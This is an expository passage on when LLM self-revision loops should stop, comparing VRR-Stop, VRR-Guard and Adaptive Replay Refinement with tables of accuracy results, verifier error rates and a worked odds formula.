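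The update in step 2 is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that the plan is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

new odds = old odds × ((1 − ρ₁)/ρ₀)^S × (ρ₁/(1 − ρ₀))^(8 − S)

If the verifier approves right plans more often than wrong ones, each approval raises the odds that the plan is right and each rejection lowers them. The formula assumes that the eight verdicts are independent. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time, the odds end up far too high or far too low.

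Wu and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model, to write, judge and revise answers to school mathematics problems. In the favourable setting, the loop ran normally. In the stress setting, the researchers made the revisions more random and changed a number or condition in the copy of the problem used for revision, but gave the verifier the original.

The difference between the settings changes what the same votes mean for the loop. The repair rate was 42.3% and the damage rate 2.0% in the favourable setting, so the break-even point was 95.4%. In the stress setting, the rates were 32.0% and 78.6%, which put the break-even point at only 28.9%. Applying the formula to a first answer with the measured rates gives these beliefs and decisions:

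| Approvals out of 8 | Favourable setting | Stress setting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23%, revise | 27%, revise |
| 5 | 66%, revise | 75%, stop |
| 6 | 92%, revise | 96%, stop |
| 7 | 99%, stop | over 99%, stop |

With six approvals in the favourable setting, the answer is probably right, but revision is so safe that another attempt is still expected to raise the chance of a right answer slightly, from 92.3% to 93.7%. VRR-Stop can require a minimum expected gain before revising again, but this minimum was zero in every experiment.

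The share of right final answers was as follows:

| Procedure | Favourable setting (200 problems) | Stress setting (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Five revisions every time | 87.5% | 11.6% |
| VRR-Stop | 84.5% | 72.2% |

In the favourable setting, VRR-Stop kept most of the benefit but stopped slightly too early on some problems. In the stress setting, it averaged only 0.72 revisions per problem and finished 60.6 percentage points ahead of the loop that always revised five times. It finished only 2.2 points ahead of making no revisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The 60.6-point lead therefore came mainly from avoiding a harmful procedure, and it is a poor guide to what the method would add to an ordinary loop, where nobody tampers with the problem.

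A simpler rule, which returns the first answer approved by a majority of the eight votes, scored 69.0%, close to VRR-Stop. Raising the threshold to 85% approval, or at least seven of the eight votes, lowered the score to 56.2%. The stricter rule sent more correct answers back for revision.

VRR-Stop even did slightly better than a version that used the true rates, which reached 69.4%. This is probably because VRR-Stop underestimated how often the verifier approved wrong answers. It therefore gave approvals too much weight and stopped sooner, which helped because revision was so harmful.

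The method also assumes that rates measured on first revisions apply to later ones. In the favourable setting, the repair rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because earlier rounds had fixed the easy errors. If the damage rate stayed at 2.0%, the break-even point fell from about 95% to 62%. A loop that continued to use the 95% figure would revise many answers it should have kept.

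A sudden change is even harder to handle. In the stress test described earlier, where the mismatched prompt appeared only at round 3, VRR-Stop finished at 69.3%, well below the 87% reached after two revisions. Choosing in advance to stop after two revisions would have required knowing that the prompt was about to change.

VRR-Stop looks only one revision ahead and, like the two-rate model, treats every plan as either right or wrong. It could therefore stop too soon on a plan that needs several revisions to become valid.

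An exact checker such as VAL makes the eight votes unnecessary, because one check shows whether the plan is correct. The remaining decision is whether to revise a failed plan, generate a new one or give up.

### Returning the best plan instead of the last

If plans are scored exactly, the best plan so far is always at least as good as the last one. Most proposals failed in Merouani and colleagues' searches, so returning the last one would usually have produced a useless result.

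With a noisy verifier, the "best" plan is the one with the most approvals, which may be wrong. It can still be a much safer choice than a later plan. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing an answer from the same saved runs in the stress setting:

| Answer returned | Right |
|---|---|
| The last one, after five revisions | 11.6% |
| The last one that a majority approved | 50.4% |
| The first one that a majority approved | 69.0% |
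| The one with the most approvals | 69.6% |

The methods in the second and third rows use the same verifier and approval standard, but their results differ by almost 19 points. Most revisions in this setting made the answer worse, and the verifier approved some of the worse answers. Continuing to revise and returning the last approved answer gave these mistaken approvals more chances to replace a correct answer.

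Choosing the answer with the most approvals can also fail badly if the verifier is weak enough. When Llama 3 8B judged its own answers under similar stress, it approved 39% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. With eight votes each, a wrong answer would receive more approvals than a right one about 35% of the time. Over five revisions, a right first answer would be compared with several wrong ones, and any one that received more approvals would replace it.

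VRR-Guard, the researchers' fallback for unreliable verifiers, requires a margin. The program starts with the first plan as its best. A new plan replaces it only if

approvals of the new plan ≥ approvals of the best plan + 5

with eight votes for each. At the end, the program returns the best plan. For the Llama verifier, the margin reduces the chance that a wrong answer replaces a right one in a single comparison from about 35% to 0.6%.

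On the Llama problems, 80.3% of first answers were right. VRR-Guard returned a right answer 79.3% of the time, compared with about 34% when the program chose the answer with the most approvals. VRR-Stop fell to 22.3% because it estimated that the verifier rejected only 8% of right answers, when the true figure was 61%. It therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of an error and revised many right answers. Collecting more verdicts made the estimate worse, since the verdicts on right and wrong answers were almost the same.

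A margin of five approvals out of eight is very conservative. A plan with four or more approvals cannot be replaced, because a rival would need at least nine and only eight are possible. Any replacement must have at least five approvals, so the program can change its best plan at most once. The loop could therefore stop as soon as its best plan has four approvals and save the rest of the budget.

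This caution lowers performance when revision works. In the favourable setting, VRR-Guard reached 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for always revising five times. The researchers also chose the margin after trying values from 0 to 8 on the same seven settings they report, so VRR-Guard may do somewhat less well on new tasks. No margin is needed if the verifier's scores are reliable, but a weak verifier requires either a large margin or more votes per plan.

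### Starting afresh when a revision changes nothing

A loop can also notice that it is stuck without judging whether the plan is right. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, do this by comparing each revision with the text it was meant to improve. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. The model writes four separate answers to a question.
2. It revises each one with the same prompt, which asks it to correct any errors and to copy the answer exactly if there are none.
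3. If the revision differs from the answer, the model revises it again.
4. If the revision is identical, the program keeps that answer as a vote and starts a fresh draw in its place.
5. When the computing budget runs out, the program returns the most common final answer.

Stopping when a revision exactly copies the current answer is safe only because the model always chooses its most probable next word and the prompt contains only the question and the current answer. The same input produces the same output, so every later revision would be another copy. If the round number, the history of earlier attempts or some randomness were added, a later revision could still change the answer.

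In one example, the model had to name the shape described by (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10, which is an ellipse. It first answered "circle". Its first two revisions rewrote most of the working but kept the wrong answer. The third corrected it to "ellipse", and the fourth copied the third exactly. A rule that ended revision once the final answer stayed the same would have stopped after the first revision and returned "circle".

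On average, stopping when the final answer stayed the same did at least as well as waiting for a revision to copy the previous text exactly. On a set of olympiad problems, the first rule gave 49.9% accuracy and the second gave 47.6%. On most of the other sets, the results were too close to separate the two rules. Waiting for the text to stop changing often spends steps on rewording that could have gone to new samples.

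When the program stopped revising settled answers, using the saved budget for fresh draws raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 mathematics problems. An ordinary majority vote over fresh draws matched the full method's 84.6% with the same computing budget, so revision did not improve accuracy there.

The method's main advantage was speed, because the program can check a long copied passage in blocks instead of producing it word by word. On part of this set, the method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 seconds for the majority vote.

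An unchanged answer can still be wrong, and the method does worse when revisions damage more answers than they repair. On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, majority voting beat the method with all five models that Bilal and colleagues tested, by up to 20.4 points. Across their experiments, the method tended to do better than voting where repairs outnumbered damaged answers, as the two-rate model would suggest.

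A planning loop should return the plan with the best score. Majority voting suits short answers, but two good itineraries are rarely identical. The loop should also compare each revision with every earlier plan, because a model can alternate between two faulty plans without ever repeating the one it was just given. When a revision matches an earlier plan, even in different wording, the loop can sample a new plan from scratch.
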